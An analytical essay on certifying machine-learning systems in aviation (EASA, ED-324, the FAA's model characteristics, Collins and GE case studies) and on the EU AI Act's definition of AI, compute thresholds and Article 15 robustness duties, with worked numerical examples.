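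Issue 1 will cover only supervised learning that finishes before use, at level C or below. If the hazard analysis gives a higher level, the developer can't use the standard. The committee presents these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Developers already have to show little about the inside of a program at level D, so the new standard makes the most difference at level C.

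Air traffic control uses different grading scales, and the draft standard covers more of these grades than EASA's guidance does. The committee's scope includes grades AL 3 and SWAL 2, which Issue 02 initially excludes. A developer of ground software could therefore follow the standard in full and still have a product that EASA has said it will not yet accept.

Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE held its own consultation that summer. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced the draft under an old title that described it as a standard for products "implementing AI", which is much broader than what the text covers. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The standard will not cover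 reinforcement learning until a later issue, and a report on what it lacks for that purpose is due in June 2027.

The delay matters because EASA wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the timing and has set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems. (The American authority is concerned instead that the draft covers development more fully than the finished model.) Until EASA recognises a standard, it can approve projects case by case, through special conditions based on the concept paper.

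### How neutral the guidance is

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's position "technologically neutral but pragmatically conservative". "Technologically neutral" is accurate for model architectures, although the preference for interpretable designs is a mild exception. None of the objectives described above mentions a convolutional filter or an attention mechanism, and a developer who changes architectures must meet the same objectives again.

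EASA's guidance is not neutral between learning paradigms. A runway finder with the same measured performance could be acceptable at level C if trained with supervised learning but only at level D if trained with unsupervised learning. EASA also reports that aviation's high safety standards push some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, so the rules already influence which techniques companies choose. That influence may be good, but it favours some techniques over others.

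The wording has also changed. EASA's 2021 draft focused on the correctness and completeness of data and, as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that a model would generalise. By 2024 the text referred to data or scenarios, which allows the use of a simulator, and to "an adequate level of confidence". The new version adds knowledge bases. Replacing guarantees with confidence was an improvement, because no developer could have given the guarantee. But "adequate" is as open to dispute as the "sufficient measures" of ISO/PAS 8800, and only a number of the kind LM-04 calls for would settle what it means.

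"Conservative" is the more accurate half of the description, and EASA deserves credit for stating its limits openly. Issue 02 acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. A manufacturer can plan around a published exclusion much more easily than around a vague requirement that an official may later interpret strictly.

### Whether to exclude what nobody can assure

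Suppose that no known evidence separates safe systems from unsafe ones for some technique, so that the ratio R is 1. The regulator can then only admit all such systems or none. If a fraction s of them are safe, each safe one brings a benefit b, and each unsafe one does harm h, admitting them is worthwhile only if

s × b > (1 − s) × h

For a function that could destroy an aircraft, h is very large and flying is already very safe without the new system, so exclusion is easy to defend. For a tool that suggests a more economical altitude to a pilot who can ignore it, h is small and the inequality may well hold. This supports EASA's decision to admit unsupervised learning at the lowest safety-relevant level while methods mature. It gives less support to ED-324's exclusion of reinforcement learning at every level. A developer can still negotiate a special condition, but that takes time and expertise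 that a small company may not have.

Excluding a technique can also lead to deaths. EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

Collision avoidance shows how arbitrary the boundary between learning paradigms can be. ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones how to avoid other aircraft, takes its advice from a large table. A computer calculated the entries by minimising a penalty that is large for collisions and small for needless alerts, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. The table for the drone version took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in under three megabytes. Imitating a table is supervised learning, so ED-324 would cover the method, though collision avoidance is more critical than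 the standard's level limit allows. A network that learned the advice through reinforcement learning would be outside the standard's scope, even if it gave identical answers in every encounter.

The committee could fairly reply that engineers can compare the imitating networks with the table entry by entry, but have no such reference for the other network. This is a reason to ask whether a trustworthy reference exists, and the learning paradigm is only a rough guide to that. Some supervised models have poor labels, and some reinforcement learning policies can be compared with an older, proven system.

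Proposed Issue 03 is meant to reduce the downsides of caution. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This risks circularity, because a developer needs good evidence of the benefit to qualify for a lower evidence requirement. The proposal makes more sense together with "shadow operations", which the post also describes, in which a system runs on real flights without anyone acting on its output.

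Shadow operation keeps h close to zero while evidence accumulates, and it works for any technique. A fleet that flies 1,000 approaches a day would need ten months to collect the 300,000 approaches from the earlier example. Shadow operation is less informative about a system that steers the aircraft itself. The human pilots keep correcting the flight path, so the recordings never include the situations that the system's own commands would have led to.

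## The FAA's approach: properties of the trained model

Most of EASA's objectives concern how a system is developed, though shadow operation tests a finished one. The FAA would put more weight on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to ED-324, the industry's draft standard, because it emphasises development processes over evaluation of "the deployed artifact itself".

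The preference fits American regulations, which set outcome requirements for aircraft systems. A system must perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for trained models too. It has less confidence in the existing guidance for software, which relies on traceability. The FAA therefore has engineers first treat the trained model as a mathematical function and study its properties, then turn the function into onboard software by traditional methods.

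Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, divides responsibility similarly in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). The paper assigns responsibility for learning assurance to the developers of the training software, and responsibility for the model's behavior to the developers of the model. EASA uses "learning assurance" much more broadly, to cover everything from the data to the verified model.

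### Six characteristics on a small model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants will have to use these characteristics to set requirements for each system, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

An invented model that recommends a cruising altitude shows how a developer might measure them. The aircraft weighs between 50 and 75 tonnes in cruise and may not fly above 41,000 feet. The developer has calculated the best altitude for five weights and fits a straight line to the results:

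altitude = 55,500 − 300 × weight

| Weight (tonnes) | Best altitude (feet) | Model's answer (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| 60 | 37,400 | 37,500 |
| 65 | 36,200 | 36,000 |
| 70 | 34,400 | 34,500 |
| 75 | 33,000 | 33,000 |

The developer then tests the model on four new weights: 57, 62, 67 and 73 tonnes. The best altitudes for those weights are 38,600, 36,800, 35,100 and 33,400 feet, so the model is off by 200, 100, 300 and 200 feet.

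| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | An average miss of 80 feet on the five original weights |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Lower altitudes for heavier aircraft, but 42,000 feet at 45 tonnes, which is above the limit |
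| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in prediction | An average miss of 200 feet on the four new weights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that at least 47% of answers are within 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | 300 feet for each tonne |
| Data completeness | Whether modelling data cover all valid inputs | Nothing between 50 and 55 tonnes, a fifth of the range |

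The confidence figure is low because there were only four tests. If only 47% of answers were within 500 feet, four random tests would still all pass about 5% of the time. To claim with the same confidence that at least 95% of answers are within 500 feet, the developer needs 59 tests with no miss larger than that.

A single characteristic can be uninformative even when the full set is not. Suppose the developer replaces the line with a fourth-degree polynomial, a more flexible curve that passes through all five original points and so has perfect precision. Its average miss on the new weights is about 270 feet, only a little worse than the line's. Yet at 50 tonnes it recommends 44,000 feet, well above the limit. Under the FAA's definition, this counts as intended behaviour because 50 tonnes is inside the operational design domain. Only the data completeness check gives any warning.

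The FAA lets the applicant set the thresholds. A 200-foot error wastes a little fuel here, but could be fatal if the function kept the aircraft clear of mountains.

### What the measurements assume

A developer could replace the line with a convolutional network or a transformer and still measure all six characteristics, so they are neutral between model architectures, but they are less neutral between kinds of output. Precision, expected error and sensitivity make most sense for a model that outputs a number. Pham distinguishes such networks from classifiers, which choose between categories such as "runway" and "no runway". A developer can count a classifier's wrong answers instead of averaging the size of its errors. Sensitivity is harder to adapt, because small changes to an image may leave the category unchanged until it suddenly flips, but the developer could measure the smallest change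 that flips it. For a model that writes sentences, errors have no obvious scale of measurement.

Precision also requires an expected output for every example, which reinforcement learning does not provide. Level of confidence is the easiest characteristic to transfer because the calculation above needs only a series of independent pass/fail tests.

All six depend on the model staying fixed, because a measurement describes only the version measured. The FAA calls a fixed model "learned AI". Its training ends before installation, and each retrained version must go through safety assurance again. "Learning AI" keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify every version, and assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The agency suggests such systems might need new regulations, with active monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 it expected the subject to remain at the research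 stage for more than three years.

This distinction is more durable than ED-324's restriction to supervised learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen counts as learned AI, so engineers can test it like any other fixed function. Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace summarised the advantage as "Same input, same output every time" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

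However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. A large transformer can pick up a new task from examples in its input. If an aircraft stored records of past flights and fed them to such a model, the model's advice could depend on those flights. The same input would still give the same output, but the input would now include the stored history, so the operational design domain would have to cover possible histories as well as aircraft weight and weather.

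Frequent retraining causes a more immediate problem. The FAA notes that data from service can quickly reveal a model's weaknesses, but that the need to assure each update limits how often a company can correct them. Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told the panel that regulators and industry should define a way to update models without full recertification.

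### The Collins cruise-altitude function

Collins Aerospace has tested the FAA's approach on a real product. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots, who can ignore the advice. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the function is only advisory, it is rated DAL D.

Collins and the FAA used an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant will resolve a certification question that existing guidance does not settle. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, write that the company began with a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, the origin and preparation of the data, and the training procedure, including tools and settings. The white paper also contained test results showing that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

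The parties then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the agency's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. The function gave pilots no new capability, and Collins chose it to test the certification path.

The approval shows that a company can get a neural network approved under the existing American process. But this network was unusually easy to check, because the older algorithm can supply the right answer for almost any input, so a developer can generate as many test cases as the budget allows. No such reference exists for a network that detects runways in camera images. The evidence also included a good deal about data and training, so in practice the FAA's approach differs less from EASA's than one would expect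 from the FAA's objection to ED-324.

### From single projects to general policy

Issue papers let the FAA learn from a real design before it writes general rules, which makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but the next company cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough. Congress is considering a bill that would make the agency publish a plan for improving the process (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). Inman and colleagues write about electric air taxis, but makers of other unusual aircraft systems use issue papers too.

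In the roadmap, the FAA planned to generalise from several projects. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo on machine learning for late 2024, and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. It set no date for advisory circulars, its usual form of published guidance.

The FAA appears to have issued no general policy on approving machine learning in aircraft by early December 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September. *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* includes a draft circular, open until 8 December, about equipment makers that want to show compliance through their own internal assurance systems. The draft defines the organisational capabilities and engineering processes they need, so the FAA has not abandoned process evidence.

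Other recent announcements concern different matters. In November the FAA's administrator said the agency was exploring AI for its own work, including certification projects (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). In June the American and European authorities agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

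### Overarching Properties

The FAA has also worked with NASA and industry on a possible alternative to the software objectives of DO-178C. Under this approach, an applicant argues that a product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
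- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the altitude model, intent concerns whether pilots want the altitude with the lowest fuel consumption even if the air there is rough. Correctness concerns the misses in the table. Innocuity would cover the recommendation of 42,000 feet for a 45-tonne aircraft, an output that no requirement calls for. A check that rejects weights below 50 tonnes would prevent it.

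These definitions do not mention code, training or data, so they apply to both handwritten software and any learned model. If the architecture changes, all three claims stay the same, but the developer has to replace most of the evidence for them. The properties also do not specify a minimum amount of evidence, so an argument based on them is open to the same criticisms as other safety cases.

Innocuity is particularly difficult to show for a neural network, because no one can identify the network's unnecessary parts. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and wants research into unexpected behavior in trained models.

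In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied both the properties and EASA's guidance to a system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's electronics from their current and voltage. The system could start a fire if it mistook another device for a light. It met key EASA objectives, but many others did not apply because they were written for systems with a human user. The properties helped the team find several defeaters, which is encouraging, though this is a single case study.

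### GE's runway study

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a function whose failure would be much more dangerous. The authors work for GE companies and wrote the report for the FAA, which published it in July without adopting it as policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed DAL A because losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic.

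The design has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each feeds a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A filter in front of each network blocks images unlike those in the training data. The flight management system compares the three results and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. If all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row, the system must announce a failure.

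For the networks, the team used public models that other researchers had trained on pictures from a flight simulator. Each picture shrinks to 8 by 16 grey squares before it reaches the network, which has only about 2,300 weights. Its creators kept it small so that a mathematical verification tool could analyse it. They trained one version for each lighting condition and another on all 179,327 training images. The table gives each version's error on test images, with lower numbers better:

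| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The version trained on all conditions is the best at night, but its error there is still four to six times its error in daylight. An assessor could not tell from these figures whether the aircraft would stay on the runway, because they combine squared errors in distance and angle. They are also averages, which can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. Even if all 26,396 test images were independent and none produced such a mistake, the test would show only that such mistakes occur in fewer than about one in 8,800 images.

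The three cameras provide less protection than one might expect. Darkness affects all of them at once, and if two or three of the networks make the same mistake, their results agree and the system announces nothing. An announcement helps only if a human can take over, which is not possible in one of the study's two scenarios. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple example, and the test images came only from a simulated camera on the right wing.

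### How the GE argument works

The study's main contribution is a set of argument templates for the three properties. Each template has a claim and several premises, and the developer must support every premise with evidence.

The premises for intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data match the foreseeable operating conditions. For correctness, the developer must show that the training was appropriate and that the model meets its requirements on a separate set of qualification data. The people who build the model must not see this set. Engineers test the model against it twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

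For innocuity, Paul and colleagues require the developer to list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then mitigate each one through a requirement on the component or on the system that receives its output. A wrong answer counts as a failure if it could lead to harm, even though everyone expects a network to give some. If the list is complete and the mitigations work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, so the developer does not have to find the unnecessary parts.

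The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty now lies in making the list complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments. They also leave open how to recognise abnormal images, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to assign a probability to a network's failures. Until these questions are answered, the argument cannot support a DAL A certificate.

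One of the study's sample requirements shows how easily a technology-neutral argument can come to depend on a particular way of building a model. To prevent errors from noisy or distorted images, it requires the training data to include every known, non-adversarial variation that can affect the output. A developer could meet this requirement and still produce a network that makes errors on noisy images. A limit on the FAA's sensitivity characteristic, such as a maximum change in estimated position when the image blurs slightly, would test the result directly and would also apply to a model built by another method.

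The templates assume a neural network that has finished supervised learning. The input filter compares images with training data, and the premises on intent rule out incorrect training samples, which requires that each sample have a correct answer. A transformer can fit this description as well as the study's small network does. A planner trained by reinforcement learning would need different premises, but the three properties would stay the same. The authors think their arguments may be adaptable to other techniques.

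### Equal functions, equal requirements

Manufacturers worry that such additional arguments will put learned systems at a disadvantage. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* states that systems performing equivalent functions should face the same safety requirements, no matter how engineers build them. The association, which represents American aerospace companies, wants regulators to judge the whole system rather than the model, and to add rules only where existing ones have gaps. Ford made the same case by pointing out that pilots do not care whether a function uses a neural network, as long as it works and alerts them when it fails.

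This is technology neutrality in the sense of equal duties. The required level of safety should be the same for every technique, because a fatal error harms passengers just as much when it comes from handwritten code. But showing that level of safety can require different evidence for different techniques, because the same test can reveal much more about one than another.

Suppose an assessor thinks a new system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the usual tests have a ratio R of 9 for handwritten code. A pass raises the odds of safety to 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence. If the same tests have an R of only 1.5 for a network, partly because code coverage adds nothing, a pass gives 60% confidence. The network's developer needs further independent evidence with an R of 6 to reach 90%. Asking both developers for identical evidence would therefore hold the network to a lower standard.

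Trained models also fail in ways that conventional analysis was not designed to find. Engineers usually list how each component can fail and trace the effects, but the FAA warns that a model's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

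The Aerospace Industries Association can accept much of this, since it allows new means of compliance where existing ones fall short. Its principle is still a useful check on rules that single out AI by name. A regulator could instead require statistical evidence from independent tests whenever a developer cannot trace a system's behaviour to its requirements. This would cover neural networks and conventional programs whose behaviour depends on thousands of hand-tuned constants. In return, the regulator could excuse the network's developer from coverage tests that provide no information about the model.

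## AI legislation: definitions, compute thresholds and delegated standards

American aerospace companies want regulators to judge what a system does, whether or not it uses AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead regulates AI specifically, so it has to define the term. Its definition mentions no technique. The Act uses a count of computing operations to identify the most powerful models, and largely leaves it to standards bodies to decide how accurate or robust a system must be.

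### From a list of techniques to the capacity to infer

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to define AI by the way developers build it. An annex to the proposal, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, by a wide variety of methods including deep learning
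- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer would not have changed whether a system counted as AI under the list, because both are deep learning. But the list's last entry included statistical approaches and search methods, so it would have classed a great deal of ordinary software as AI. Fitting a trend line to sales figures is a statistical approach, for example, and a satellite navigator uses a search method to find the shortest route. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes this as the main criticism of the list. Other critics feared that a list would miss techniques nobody had invented yet. The European Commission had planned to keep the list current through delegated acts, which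 are amendments it can make unless Parliament or the member governments object, but some scholars doubted that the Commission could act fast enough.

In December 2022 the member governments narrowed the definition to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, a summary on a Commission website, they wanted clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. The final Act's definition names no techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, still gives machine learning and logic-based methods as ways of doing this, and it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

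Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system must perform inference to count as AI. It may keep learning while in use, but this is not required. Autonomy requires only some independence from human control, and a program has this if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly.

### What the broader wording costs

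The Act does not fix how much of a system the data must determine before the system "infers". Poretschkin separates five levels:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule that people wrote in full |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared formulas to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The form of the calculation itself | A decision tree |
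| 4 | The features on which the calculation works | A deep neural network |

The difficult cases are at levels 1 and 2. They matter because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and many banks score customers with logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. In one of Poretschkin's scorecards, an applicant who earns between 3,000 and 5,000 a month loses 3 points, and one who has paid late once loses 13. Suppose analysts at one bank choose income and late payments as the variables, while an algorithm at another bank picks the same two from a long list. Both banks could have identical scorecards and turn down the same customers, but only the second bank's scorecard might count as AI.

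The guidelines make this harder to settle. They exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression", because these can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that under recital 12 the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. In *EU*, the law firm Linklaters finds the exclusion odd, since many AI tools only solve optimisation problems. Training a neural network is also an optimisation problem, because it minimises an error.

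The Commission also suggests that long-established use may indicate basic data processing. If applied beyond optimisation, this test would favour convolutional networks, which banks used to read cheques in the 1990s, over transformers, although an architecture's age has little to do with how it fails.

Engineers have trouble with the definition too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 practitioners at a large industrial company an online questionnaire for classifying their own AI projects under the Act. Among the critical difficulties practitioners faced was interpreting the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations with worked examples helped considerably. The data predate the guidelines, so some of the confusion may have eased since.

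The uncertainty matters little for most safety functions. A network that detects pedestrians is at level 4 whatever its architecture, and it would count as AI on any reading of the definition. The definition is therefore durable for complex models. It is a less useful guide to danger, because a braking controller with thousands of hand-tuned constants is outside the Act even if nobody can predict its behaviour.

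In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, added an annex of codes for specifying which kinds of AI an independent assessment body is competent to examine. The codes cover symbolic AI, machine learning on images, text, sound or structured data, generative AI, and emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Listing techniques is much safer for this purpose because, if the list goes out of date, an assessor needs a new code but no product falls outside the law. Most of the machine-learning codes are also based on the type of data, so a pedestrian detector keeps its code when its architecture changes.

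### Models without a single purpose

Critics took longer to notice another weakness in the 2021 proposal. It attached duties to a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a lift, but a large language model has no single purpose. Its developer sells access to thousands of companies. If one of them used the model to sort applicants, that company would have borne the duties under the proposal, even though it had no access to the training data and no means of changing the model.

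The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added an article on general-purpose AI systems to its compromise text in late 2021. After ChatGPT appeared a year later, the negotiators wrote a separate chapter of duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The old list already covered these models, since they are a form of deep learning. The unstated assumption that a product has one use had gone out of date, and a broader definition of AI would not have corrected it.

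### Machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers equipment such as presses and industrial robots and applies from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves.

A camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close clearly needs outside assessment if its network keeps adjusting its weights in the factory. If the weights are frozen, the need for assessment depends on whether "self-evolving" includes behaviour that evolved only during training, and the regulation does not define the term. A manufacturer who wants to avoid the expense of assessment will prefer the narrower reading, which covers only systems that keep learning in use.

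The AI Act, by contrast, covers systems whether or not they learn after sale. The machinery wording, like the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI, reflects a real difference in risk and applies equally to every architecture. But a frozen deep network is still opaque enough to justify an outside assessor, and the narrow reading would let the manufacturer assess it alone.

### Counting training operations

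The heaviest duties in the general-purpose chapter apply only to models with "systemic risk". Nobody had a reliable way to measure that risk directly, so the legislature chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training as a proxy, which developers can calculate.

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Parameters are what the model's weights are usually called in this context. Working out how to adjust them takes about four more operations each. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

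C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 in several sizes. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24. For the version with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, C is 3.8 × 10^25.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes such capabilities above 10^25 operations, so the larger Llama is above the threshold and the smaller one just below it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's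 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using factors that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex that lists them.

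California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Neither law would cover the larger Llama, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

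Compute has practical advantages as a trigger because it does not depend on a choice of benchmark and developers know it early. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals presume providers know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take so much planning. The rule is also worded the same way for every architecture, although the capability gained from a given number of operations can vary between architectures.

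### Where compute and capability part

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so it uses only a small share of its parameters on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them. The law counts operations that the computers actually performed, so the lower figure is correct and DeepSeek-V3 is below the European threshold.

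DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the larger Llama's training operations but scored 76% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with Llama's 73%. A European regulator relying only on the compute presumption would have examined Llama, the lower-scoring model, and not DeepSeek-V3.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, widens the gap between training compute and capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers with worked reasoning from its stronger model R1. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 1.5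 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/6,000 of the European threshold.

The AI Act partly addresses this. Its recitals count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but do not mention those used to train the teacher model. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, a smaller variant derived from a general-purpose model also counts as a general-purpose model, but this brings only the basic duties. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

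Reasoning models further change the relation between training compute and capability. DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. This used about 5% as much processor time as the original training and raised the score on the same competition from 39% to 80%. The extra training counts towards a compute threshold but adds little to the total.

Computing at run time does not count toward training thresholds. An early version of R1 solved 71% of the problems when it answered each one once. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 87% without further training. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in run-time computing could derail regulation based on training thresholds. A user with a large budget can get better results from a model than its developer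 measured, and no figure fixed before release can include what the user will spend.

### A threshold as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. It argues that a threshold should not determine by itself what safety measures a developer must take. On this view, the larger Llama's score is not a serious problem, because its developer undergoes an examination that finds little, at some expense. The defense works less well for DeepSeek-V3, because a capable model that the filter misses goes unexamined unless somebody notices it and the Commission uses its power to designate it.

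This defence also implies that the threshold should be low, because an unnecessary examination does far less harm than a missed one. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a relative threshold, set at a fraction of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

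*Article 51* (European Commission) allows the Commission to adjust the compute thresholds to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements can call for a lower threshold, but cheaper hardware makes large training runs common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to find the leading models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes that as the aim and puts the cost of reaching 10^25 at tens of millions of euros.

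Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold meant to catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon therefore has to fall over time, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise. A single threshold cannot do both, so the Commission needs its power of designation to cover dangerous models that fall below it.

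Revenue tests avoid this difficulty because a company's income doesn't depend on model architecture. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and propose regulating large developers as organisations, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. This approach suits duties such as protecting models from theft, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, a case that distillation makes more plausible.

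### Article 15 and the standards it needs

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system continues to learn, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. Providers must also protect high-risk systems, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

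These duties would still apply after almost any change of architecture. An attacker could corrupt the training data of a transformer as easily as that of a convolutional network, and a driving model that obeys an instruction on a roadside placard has received an input designed to cause a mistake. But a provider cannot tell from Article 15 whether a detector that misses one hand in a thousand is accurate enough for a machine with moving blades.

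Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were to take effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

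In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft standard if its public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Without the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so the first edition of a standard may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

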